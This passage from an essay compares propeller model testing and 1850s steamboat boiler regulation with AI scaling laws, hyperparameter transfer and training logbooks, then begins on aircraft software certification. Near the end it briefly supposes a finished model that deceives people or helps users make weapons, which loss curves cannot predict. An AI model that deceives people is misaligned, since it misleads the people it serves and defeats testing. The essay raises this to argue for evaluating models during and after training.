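where *V* is the speed of the air, *n* the number of turns per second and *d* the diameter. The ratio gives the number of diameters that the aircraft moves forward during one turn, and it largely fixes the angle at which each part of the blade meets the air. A small propeller turning fast and a large one of the same shape turning slowly should therefore behave alike if the ratio is the same for both. Durand also divided the thrust by ρ*d*²*V*², where ρ is the density of the air, and the torque by ρ*d*³*V*². This gave him coefficients that do not depend on size, so one pair of curves could serve every propeller of a given shape.

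One of his own examples shows how a designer would use them. An 8-foot propeller, shaped like model 1, makes 1,200 turns a minute on an aircraft flying at 72 miles an hour at 3,000 feet. In feet and seconds, *V* is 105.6, *n* is 20 and *d* is 8, so the ratio is 0.66. At 0.66 the chart for model 1 gives a thrust coefficient of 0.00685, and the air at that height weighs 0.071 pounds per cubic foot. The thrust is then

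0.00685 × 0.071 × 8² × 105.6² ≈ 347 pounds

The torque can be calculated from the other curve in the same way, without building the 8-foot propeller. It is 393 pound-feet, so the engine has to supply about 90 horsepower, 74 per cent of which goes into moving the aircraft.

In practice a designer more often knew the engine's power, its turning speed and the aircraft's speed, and wanted the diameter. She could not work out the ratio without the diameter, so Durand redrew the results on logarithmic scales, which let her find the diameter from what she knew by drawing a few lines. She could also use the charts to see the trade-offs of each choice. Cambered blades, for example, absorbed between 11 and 35 per cent more power than flat-faced ones, but used it less efficiently.

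### How far the models could be trusted

Durand listed some fifteen properties of the propeller, the air and the operating conditions that might affect the result, including the viscosity of the air, its compressibility, and the bending of the blades under load. Exact similarity would require several ratios to match at once, which he showed is possible only when the model has the same size and speed as the original. He therefore ignored viscosity, because the flow around a propeller is so turbulent, and for most purposes he ignored compressibility and bending too. This left only his ratio, *V*/(*nd*). Durand admitted that only experience, not abstract reasoning, could justify these omissions.

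Tests mostly supported him. Four propellers of the same shape, with diameters from 30 to 48 inches, gave nearly the same coefficients. In 1924 Lesley took charge of a harder test, flight trials of five full-size propellers, each roughly 8 feet across, on a VE-7 aeroplane. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) reports that the efficiencies were close to those of the matching models, but thrust and power were both 6 to 10 per cent higher than the model results implied. Efficiency matched better because it is the ratio of useful power to absorbed power, and the two had risen together. A designer who knew this could still use the charts and allow for the difference.

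Durand and Lesley also compared the tests with theory, in *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*. Airfoil theory treats a propeller blade as a row of small wings and adds up the forces on them. They used it to compute 300 power coefficients for 80 of the models, with *V*/(*nd*) in the normal working range. The average error was 7.6 per cent. A fixed correction would not have removed the errors, because 153 values were too low and 147 too high. The theory also needed several corrections that nobody had a generally accepted way to calculate. Durand and Lesley had left these out, hoping that the errors would follow a simple pattern. The errors did not, and they concluded that this simple form of the theory was good enough only for approximate estimates and for comparing designs.

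Aircraft engineers used the catalogue of test data for many years, and other researchers also found regularities in it. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, a NACA study, plots the speed of the air behind a propeller against the speed of the blade tips and gets a straight line under flight conditions. The line depends mainly on the blade's effective width and pitch, so a designer could estimate how a new, similar propeller would perform.

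### A formula for loss

The nearest thing in AI to Durand's charts is the scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models to find one. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (weights, for the most part) and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hoffmann and colleagues varied size and data in a planned way, as Durand had varied pitch and width, and fitted the final losses with

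*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because text is never fully predictable (nobody can be sure which word follows "my sister's name is"). The term *A*/*N*^α is the penalty for the network's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the penalty for the limited amount of training text. Both penalties shrink as *N* and *D* grow, but more and more slowly. There is a standard statistical argument for using these three terms, but the values of the five constants (*E*, *A*, *B*, α and β) come only from the fit.

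The paper's rounded constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 406.4 divided by about 4,870, or 0.083. The data penalty is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so a loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability *p* of about e^−1.94, or 14 per cent.

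Developers mainly use the formula to divide up a budget. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run, *C*, is roughly 6*ND*, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. If we substitute *D* = *C*/(6*N*) into the formula and set the slope with respect to *N* to zero, the best division satisfies

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

A one per cent increase in model size should reduce the loss by the same amount as a one per cent increase in data. If it doesn't, the developer can reduce the loss further by moving computing power from one to the other.

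Developers had been relying on a faulty rule for scaling up models. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computing power. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computing power as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and, at a quarter of the size, cost much less to run.

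"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) traced the advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The learning rate normally falls during a run, and the final loss is best when the fall is timed to finish with the training data. The 2020 paper used one schedule for every model, so its losses for shorter runs were measured while the learning rate was still too high. Those losses were worse than properly scheduled short runs would have produced. This made training on less text look like a poor use of computing power and biased the advice on how to divide that power between model size and training data.

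### The corrected constants

Hoffmann and colleagues had also made a mistake, although it didn't harm their model, Chinchilla. They had estimated the best division of compute between parameters and training tokens in three ways. Two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but the published formula implies about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they read each point's position from the scatter plot in the original paper and recovered its loss from its colour, to an accuracy of about 0.01. This gave them 240 usable runs.

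Their new fit gave different constants: *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the two fits compare as follows.

| Constants | *E* | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

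The predicted losses differ by less than 2 per cent, but the data penalty has more than halved, and the penalties determine how a developer should divide a budget between model size and data. With the old constants, the two sides of the balance equation are 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data, which implies that Chinchilla needed far more text and fewer parameters. With the new constants, both sides are 0.028, so Chinchilla was almost exactly balanced.

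There were two causes. The published exponent β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical run. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller result made the fit look finished. Hoffmann's group confirmed this. One clue had been the implausibly narrow range of uncertainty they published, which would have needed about 600,000 training runs when they had probably done fewer than 500.

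This is quite a good example of engineers checking one another's design data. The formula was public, outsiders could test it, and the group that had made the mistake explained it. Chinchilla also used three methods, which protected it from an error in one of them. But the wrong constants went uncorrected for two years in a paper that many developers relied on, and the outsiders had to recover the data from the colours in a picture.

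With the corrected constants, α and β are nearly equal, which is why the rule of 20 tokens per parameter works over a wide range of budgets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio as a power of the budget, with an exponent close to zero when α ≈ β. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a thousandfold increase in computing power lowers the ratio by only about 16 per cent. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is best only for minimising the training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may train a small model on much more text, because a small model is cheaper to run. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text, just as Durand's curves depended on the shape of the blade.

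### How far the formula reaches

Durand's charts mostly let designers interpolate. The full-size propellers in the 1924 trials were less than three times the diameter of the models, and their features lay within or near the tested range. AI developers use scaling laws to extrapolate far beyond their data. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated from runs of at most 3 × 10²¹ operations to Gopher's budget, which was about 190 times larger.

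*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When it is fitted only to the runs that used less compute, its errors in predicting the larger runs increase with the difference in compute. An engineer would expect this of a fitted curve, and would want to know the error at each difference in compute before relying on it.

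The best-known success is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report says that the company predicted the model's final loss on a body of its own computer code, which was not in the training data, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results. The formula, a power of the computing budget plus a constant, was simpler than Hoffmann's, and the report shows the final loss lying very close to the curve. The prediction is impressive but hard for anyone else to build on, because OpenAI did not publish the model's size, its data or its computing budget. Durand, by contrast, published his charts so that other laboratories could check them and aircraft makers could use them.

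### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Scaling laws assume that the other hyperparameters are well chosen at every model size. The step size η is especially difficult because a value that works for a small network can ruin the training of a large one.

The reason is fairly simple. Suppose a unit in the network adds up *m* inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Adam, the optimiser that most developers have used for language models, moves each weight by roughly η whatever the slope. The moves tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one step changes the sum by about

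*m* × η × (typical size of an input)

If the developer makes the network 32 times wider without changing the step size η, each step changes the sum 32 times as much, and training may become unstable. Dividing η by 32 keeps the change the same size. A step size of 0.01 that worked with 256 inputs becomes about 0.0003 with 8,192.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, sets such rules for the starting weights and step sizes in every layer. Under μP, the best step size stays roughly constant as the network gets wider, so a developer can find it on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and then use it on a wide one. Greg Yang and colleagues, who introduced the method, tuned a network of 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7 per cent as much compute as the final training run, and the resulting model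 outperformed the published version.

Simon and colleagues list μP next to nondimensionalisation, the physicist's practice of rewriting a problem in ratios without units, as Durand did with *V*/(*nd*). Both methods depend on working out what has to stay the same when the size changes, so μP has more theory behind it than the scaling laws do. But its basic rules cover width, not how long to train or how to time the fall in step size, the setting that misled Kaplan's group. For hyperparameters other than size and training length, Hoffmann and colleagues relied on existing work and on rules of thumb from experiments.

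### Where prediction stops

Durand's charts gave thrust, which was what the aircraft designer wanted. Developers, by contrast, want a low loss only because they hope it will bring the abilities people want, such as answering medical questions correctly or writing code that runs.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested how often performance on a task improves predictably as loss falls. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had proposed a formula linking loss to performance. The tasks came from well-known benchmarks. Only 18 of them (39 per cent) followed a smooth curve of the kind the formula describes. On the other 28, as loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly improved.

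To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their loss on some common text, and the choice of that text also affected the results. On one question-answering task, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4, but later when it was measured on computer code. This seemingly technical choice could have determined which collection a developer picked.

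Results also differed between laboratories. The two studies that Lourie and colleagues compared had ten tasks in common, and they show three of these with different trends. On one test of common sense, results followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in the other, where the models chose from fewer possible answers. On another task, one study showed no trend because its models' losses were too similar.

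Part of the unpredictability comes from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per token the score is 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90 per cent. The score seems to jump even though the ability improves smoothly. A less strict measure can remove some of these jumps but not all of them. Lourie and colleagues cite work in which sudden improvements remained after the measure changed.

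Their figure of 39 per cent describes only one set of tasks and one set of models. The models in the second study had at most a billion parameters, and a task that shows no trend among models too weak to attempt it may show a predictable one among stronger models. A frontier developer can also choose which tasks it tries to predict. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, using models trained with up to a thousand times less computing power to forecast its success on a subset of programming problems. It said that some other abilities remained hard to predict. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may fix the problem, just as training went from notoriously difficult to routine. They advise each developer to check that a trend exists in its own setting before relying on it, and Durand took the same view of similarity.

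### What training diaries record

Even if the loss is predictable, a team still has to keep the training run going until it finishes. Most companies don't describe this work, but a few teams have published their records of it.

The best-known training logbook is the one Meta's researchers released in 2022 with OPT-175B, a model of about GPT-3's size. The run took around two months on 992 graphics processors. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. At several points the loss shot up and did not come back down. The engineers then returned to a copy of the network saved before the trouble, lowered the step size, and tried again. They also switched to a different optimiser partway through, found that the loss stopped improving, and switched back. These were sensible responses, but nobody had derived them from a theory or looked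 them up in a table.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a longer account in 2025, *The Smol Training Playbook*. It describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The team had tested its main design choices on small runs but still had to restart training after about a trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the planned total. The loss had been falling as expected, but saved copies of the network did worse on tests than an older model with about half as many parameters had done at the same stage. After ruling out other causes, the team found a bug in the code that split the network across several processors. The bug made different parts of the network start from the same random numbers instead of different ones.

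That bug deserves more attention than the crashes because it barely showed in the quantity that developers predict best. The team found it only because they had kept comparable results from an earlier model. They followed good engineering practice by keeping records, testing during the run, changing one thing at a time, and publishing the cause.

Trial and error in the workshop also does not show that a field is a craft. When Lesley's group installed the engine for the 1924 flights, it ran roughly and would not turn the propellers at the expected speed. Durand and Lesley report that the group tried a different fuel, which did not help. It then repaired a small leak, replaced both magnetos (which supply the sparks) and fixed the fuel mixture in one position. The trouble stopped, but because the group had made these changes together, nobody could say which had cured it. The engine also lost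 about 3½ per cent of its power over the flights, which the two men had to allow for in their calculations. The engine trouble did not affect the propeller's design, but when an engineer lowers the step size during a training run, the change affects the weights that the run produces.

### What developers can design to

AI developers can design a training run to reach a chosen final loss, provided they use a recipe they have already tried at several smaller sizes and do not extrapolate too far. They can choose the model's size and the amount of training text to suit a budget, including the later cost of running the model, and set a wide network's learning rate by tuning it on a narrow one. By Vincenti's standard this is design data, even if the companies keep much of it private. Developers can also forecast scores on some tasks, after checking that those scores follow a trend.

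Developers mostly discover the rest of a model's behaviour after training it. A better scaling law would not help much with rare behaviour, because the loss is an average over every token. If a dangerous behaviour depends on one token in a million, and the probability the model gives to those tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the loss on each of them rises from 0.7 to 4.6, but the average rises by only about 0.000004. That is thousands of times smaller than the error in the losses Besiroglu and colleagues read off the chart. Two models could have the same loss to four decimal places while one was far more willing to help a user make a weapon. Later rounds of training, on example conversations and ratings, change such behaviour again, and the formula fitted to the first round does not cover them.

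A developer can therefore know quite accurately how well a model will predict text before paying to train it, and still have to wait until the model is finished to find out whether it deceives people. Durand and Lesley tested full-size propellers in flight even though they had good charts. AI developers have to rely much more than they did on testing the finished product, and where a dangerous ability might appear between one model and the next, they need to run such tests during training too.

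## Steamboat boiler rules written before the science was settled

Boiler inspectors in the 1850s also had to rely on testing the finished product, because neither they nor the scientists who advised the government could calculate when a steamboat's boiler would explode. Congress made rules anyway, and explosions on the western rivers of the United States, chiefly the Mississippi and the Ohio, became much rarer. Historians and economists disagree about how much the rules contributed to the decline.

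### What people knew about explosions in the 1820s

James Watt ran his engines on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. Steamboat builders adopted them, and the boilers were soon killing passengers and crew. In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, Leveson (1992), a computer scientist who works on safety, explains that engineers quickly learned how steam acts in the cylinder but knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler, how corrosion affects it, or why it bursts. In LeCun's example of the steam engine, the boiler was the part where people died because the theory was missing.

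Boatmen knew that boilers tended to explode when the water inside them was low, although they could not say why (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). Western boats had cylindrical iron boilers with flues, which are pipes that carry hot gas through the water. When the water falls below the top of a flue, the fire heats the exposed metal and weakens it. Most explosions happened at or near a landing, because the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning.

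Sensible boiler rules were proposed as early as 1817, by a panel that could not work out why boilers exploded. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, describes how the panel, appointed by the Philadelphia city council, still recommended that every boiler have two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and that boilers be tested much as gunmakers tested barrels. The state legislature ignored the proposals. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* notes that a House of Commons committee recommended inspecting the boilers of passenger steamships in the same year. Congress enacted rules very like Philadelphia's 35 years later, so the lack of a theory was probably not the main obstacle. Most legislators did not want to interfere with private business. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one bill, said that he had never met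 with an accident, and that he always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

Engineers had fitted boilers with safety valves and with fusible plugs, pieces of soft metal meant to melt if a boiler became too hot, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames this partly on the engineers' poor understanding of boilers and partly on their assumption that operators would be careful. Many operators had little training and made more money if they overrode the valve. The Commissioner of Patents later estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

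### The Franklin Institute's experiments

Craftsmen and scientists in Philadelphia set up the Franklin Institute in 1824 to apply science to the mechanical arts. Its committee on boiler explosions, formed in 1830, could not afford experiments and planned to send questionnaires instead. That February the *Helen McGregor* had exploded at Memphis, killing perhaps 60 people, and the House of Representatives had asked Samuel Ingham, the Treasury Secretary, to look into boiler accidents. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered it money. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, thought about $1,500 would be enough. Historians usually count Ingham's funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

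Bache's group built a small glass boiler, so that they could watch the water, and an iron one three feet long. Between 1831 and 1836 they used these and other test boilers to check the explanations then in circulation:

- Some people thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The group showed that the water did not break down.
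- Others thought that water pumped into a boiler full of very hot steam would flash into more steam and burst it. When the group tried this the pressure fell, and the more water they added, the further it fell.
- Steamboat men in the West believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. The group took boilers to an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia and raised the pressure gradually, and the boilers exploded anyway.

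The quarry result was probably the most useful to a regulator. It showed that a slow rise in pressure, as well as a sudden surge, could burst a boiler. Each boiler therefore had a pressure it could not bear, and an inspector could try to keep it well below that. If only sudden surges could burst boilers, a limit on the ordinary working pressure would not have prevented explosions.

A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at different temperatures. The Franklin Institute issued the first part of its report on explosions in 1836 and sent the report on materials to Congress the next year. Its members recommended inspection, minimum standards for safety devices and for the people who ran boilers, and penalties. They did so without a full theory of explosions. According to Leveson, a proper understanding of how boilers generate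 steam came well after the middle of the century.

### What the Acts of 1838 and 1852 required

Congress did not act until the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151 people, by Langlois and colleagues' count. The Act it passed that year was the first federal safety regulation, and it was weak. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the Act did not say what they should look for. The inspectors' only pay for this work was the $5 that the owner paid them for each inspection. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, often because the owner had no money.

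The second Act, which the U.S. Congress approved on 30 August 1852, contained numbers. It took as its standard a new boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, and allowed it to work at up to 110 psi. Inspectors had to rate every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with the standard one. The Act left the calculation to them, but the mechanics of a thin cylinder are simple. The stress in the plate is

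stress = *pd*/(2*t*)

where *p* is the pressure, *d* the diameter and *t* the thickness of the plate. In the standard boiler this comes to 110 × 42/(2 × 0.25), or 9,240 psi. A 48-inch boiler made of the same plate reaches that stress at about 96 psi, so 96 should be its limit.

The inspectors also had to test each boiler before its first use and once a year afterwards, by pumping it full of water to a pressure above its working limit. The ratio of test pressure to working limit was 165 to 110, or 4 to 3 for low-pressure boilers. Water barely compresses, so it stores little energy, and a weak boiler usually splits and leaks during the test instead of exploding. A boiler that held 165 psi would probably hold 110 for another year, unless heat, corrosion and wear reduced its strength by a third. Congress chose this margin without any theory of how quickly boilers decay.

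Other provisions covered engineers and inspectors. An engineer needed a licence, which lasted a year and depended on his character and habits as well as his knowledge. Anyone who deliberately weighted a safety valve could be fined $200 and imprisoned for up to 18 months, and inspectors could put one valve out of the crew's reach. Licensed engineers had to point out defects and report serious accidents or lose their licences, and inspectors could question witnesses under oath. The boat's owner no longer paid the inspectors. They swore to a certificate that named the waters on which the boat could run, an early example of an operating domain.

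### How much the 1852 Act achieved

John Burke, a historian of technology, gave the standard account in a 1966 article, "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power". He wrote that the unregulated system was failing, and that public outcry and the arguments of technically informed people gradually overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Leveson, relying on Burke, writes that the 1852 Act corrected the problems with steamboat boilers.

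Langlois and colleagues, who are economists, tested whether the system had really been failing. Their text is a first draft, dated May 1994, and uses figures from Denault's doctoral thesis. They divided explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the number of miles that passengers and crew travelled. These are averages of their yearly rates, with the deaths per year worked out from their rates and traffic figures:

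| Years | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.044 | 0.24 | 18 |
| 1848–52 | 0.008 | 0.11 | 180 |
| 1853–57 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 46 |

The explosion rate had fallen by about four fifths before there was an effective law. By 1848–52 the death rate was close to that of American cars in the mid-1940s, although the car figures are per vehicle-mile and the steamboat figures leave out fires and snags. But traffic had grown nineteenfold, so ten times as many people were dying each year. Burke and the economists can therefore both be right, because each journey was getting safer while newspaper readers were seeing more disasters.

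Contemporary and popular counts of deaths should be read with some care. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the Act, but the draft's rates imply only 238 on the western rivers in all of 1852. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counts 80 explosion deaths that year and calls it by far the best year under the new law, but the draft shows only 10 in 1853.

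To separate the effect of the 1852 Act from the trend over time, Langlois and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the explosion rate using the year, the average age of the fleet, how crowded the boats were, and a marker for the years after the Act. The explosion rate after the Act was about 65 per cent lower than expected from the other factors (coefficient −1.049). For deaths, the drop was about 83 per cent (coefficient −1.755). A similar marker for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant. When they moved the 1852 marker to 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared, and at 1854 or 1856 it was weaker.

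They also continued the pre-1852 trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. Their projected rate, multiplied by the traffic, gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860. There were actually 47. The gap narrowed from more than four to one in 1853 to less than two to one in 1860, so on this projection the Act partly brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

The draft has some errors. For example, it reports a statistic of 5.31 for one test of whether the relationships changed after 1852, but the printed figures give about 3.9. Both values are above the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion still holds. A more serious problem is that steamboats were also changing in other ways at about the same time. They were adopting the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was stopped at a landing. Glass water gauges became practicable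 around 1850, and boilermakers were replacing cast-iron boiler heads with wrought iron. The Act then required gauges and a water supply that worked while the boat was stopped, so it may be responsible for only some of the effect of these devices.

Langlois and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the government may have done more for safety by paying for research and spreading it than by regulating. They argue that the Franklin Institute's report reached few boatmen at first, because only 500 copies existed apart from the version in the Institute's journal. In 1849 a Patent Office report with long extracts from it came out in 10,000 copies. But their regressions don't measure research or who read it, and if 1849 had been a turning point, the marker for 1850 should probably have shown it. The slow spread of research could have contributed to the steady downward trend, along with better workmanship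 and other changes. The statistics support the 1852 Act much more directly than they support the research. The effects of the two are also hard to separate, because the Act required the inspection and minimum standards that the Institute had recommended.

### The Evans safety guard

The research also led regulators to a device that failed. Cadwallader Evans, a son of Oliver Evans, spent nearly twenty years on a "safety guard" to warn the engineer when his boiler was in danger. The final version, from 1850, used a fusible alloy, a metal mixture meant to melt at a chosen temperature. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes it as the direct product of a government-funded laboratory, and Bache had designed a similar device.

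Evans's guard had passionate supporters. Captain Thomas Haldeman saw the *Knoxville* blow up beside his own boat at New Orleans in December 1850. He wrote that the *Knoxville*'s engineer had refused that same day to buy Evans's pamphlet on explosions, saying he understood his business. Haldeman thought the law should require owners to carry the guard. The 1852 Act required only fusible metal on the flues, but the Treasury promoted Evans's guard as the way to use it, and by 1855 hundreds of boats had one.

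The engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". They objected to losing control of their own machinery, and officials wanted the guard because they did not trust the engineers. The engineers' motives were mixed, but the device does not seem to have worked well. One reason is that its alloy had to melt within a narrow temperature range. For new boilers, the Act accepted an alloy on the outer boilers that melted at the temperature steam reaches at 10 psi above the working pressure. Modern steam tables put steam over boiling water at about 344°F at 110 psi and 350°F at 120 psi, a difference of about six degrees. The Franklin Institute had already found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of such an alloy and change its melting point. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a tube, but in the 1850s chemists were still trying to make an accurate alloy.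 By the early 1860s the engineers had won and the guard was abandoned.

Nobody can tell from the explosion figures whether the guard helped or did harm, because the low rates of the 1850s coincide with its use and the data stop in 1860. Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to the pressure tests. Requiring a pressure test also had the advantage of setting a result the boiler had to achieve while leaving the builder free to choose how. With the guard, the Treasury had committed itself to one mechanism, and when it disappointed, officials spent years trying to improve its alloy.

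### From steamboats to the ASME code

Disasters continued after the 1852 Act. In April 1865, three of the *Sultana*'s four boilers exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,500 people died. The Act also did not cover boilers on land, which were spreading through factories. *Boiler Explosions*, an 1869 article in Scientific American, left aside the ultimate causes of explosions and called the conditions of safety "few and easily complied with", although it acknowledged that some boilers burst even when all these conditions seemed to have been met.

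In Britain, land boilers had no compulsory inspection either. Bartrip gives 104 recorded explosions in the 1840s, 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s, though the rise partly reflects better records and more boilers. A factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above him. Until the 1880s the only official inquiry was a coroner's inquest. Juries who knew nothing about boilers nearly always returned a verdict of accidental death, and the engineer William Fairbairn complained that people took this as a licence to repeat the neglect. Boiler owners' associations and insurers proposed that an expert attend each inquest.

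By 1905 boiler explosions killed only 14 people a year in Britain, compared with 383 in the United States. Leveson attributes this to high standards that Britain finally enforced. But Bartrip finds that Parliament never set up regular state inspection of land boilers, so Britain seems to have relied on private inspection and, from the 1880s, better inquiries into the causes of explosions. Neither author adjusts the deaths for the number of boilers in use.

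American insurers took a similar role. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened a year after the *Sultana* disaster, and according to Design World, its inspectors set high standards for construction. An insurer has to pay for explosions, so it has a reason to find out which boilers burst, even if it cannot explain why. *Learning from ignorance* (Safety in Engineering, 2022) describes progress in these decades as largely empirical, with designers and operators learning from accidents.

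Private inspection was not enough in the United States. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the ten years after the society's founding in 1880. Typical engine working pressures had risen from 30 psi in 1850 to 80 psi in 1890. Manufacturers wanted uniform rules too. *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (Meier, 1903) describes their association urging federal inspectors to revise the steamboat rules. In March 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted a short set of rules, which included a 25 psi limit for cast-iron boilers.

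ASME published its first Boiler Code in 1914, with rules for building stationary boilers and for the pressures they could bear. Some engineers thought it too complicated, some manufacturers objected to any limit on pressure, and one boilermaker accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. The science was much better by then than in 1852, when Congress set a pressure limit for steamboats, but factory owners in most states could still run boilers that no inspector would have allowed on a steamboat.

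### What made the rules work

Leveson wrote her paper because she thought software was at the stage boilers had reached in the early nineteenth century. She wanted engineers to keep safety-critical programs simple and to retain independent safety devices until they had good evidence about the software. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed the usual hardware interlocks and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave patients massive overdoses.

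Leveson was also wary of bad standards, and her example resembles the Evans guard. Aircraft makers used N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 cases, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a million. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and experiments cast doubt on the assumption of independence. Government agencies had certified systems partly on the basis of that assumption. Leveson preferred standards that state general criteria for an acceptable method, along with competent people who take responsibility for choosing one.

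Some boiler rules worked without a theory of explosions, but they needed favourable conditions. The danger came largely from one quantity, pressure, which an inspector could raise with a pump and a crew could read on a gauge. Bache's group could find breaking points by bursting boilers in a quarry, and Johnson could find them by tearing iron apart in his machine. The design also changed slowly. By the end of the 1830s, western steamboats had a standard engine with cylindrical boilers, typically 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron. Congress could write those dimensions into law in 1852 because boilers on the river still had them.

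AI developers can test a model until it fails more cheaply than Bache could burst a boiler, since the model survives the test. But models have no single load that corresponds to a boiler's pressure, and developers replace their designs within months, so a limit based on last year's model may not fit this year's. The 1852 Act also provided for inspectors whom the owner did not pay, a duty to report accidents, and the power to question witnesses under oath. These provisions required no knowledge of boilers, so Congress could have included them in 1838.

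## Certifying neural networks in aircraft and driverless cars

A boiler inspector could pump a boiler past its working pressure and see whether it held. Software has no equivalent test, so aviation regulators approve it largely by examining how its makers specified, wrote and tested it. That approach depends on people having written the software's behaviour, but a neural network's behaviour comes from training, so aviation regulators have extended their checks to data and training. Driverless cars went into service in the United States with much less approval beforehand, and the best evidence of their safety is their crash record.

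### How regulators approve aircraft software

Engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed. On a large airliner, a failure is catastrophic if it would probably destroy the aircraft and kill many of the people on board, and regulators want the probability of such a failure to be below about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure, which is one grade down, and 10⁻⁵ for a major one.

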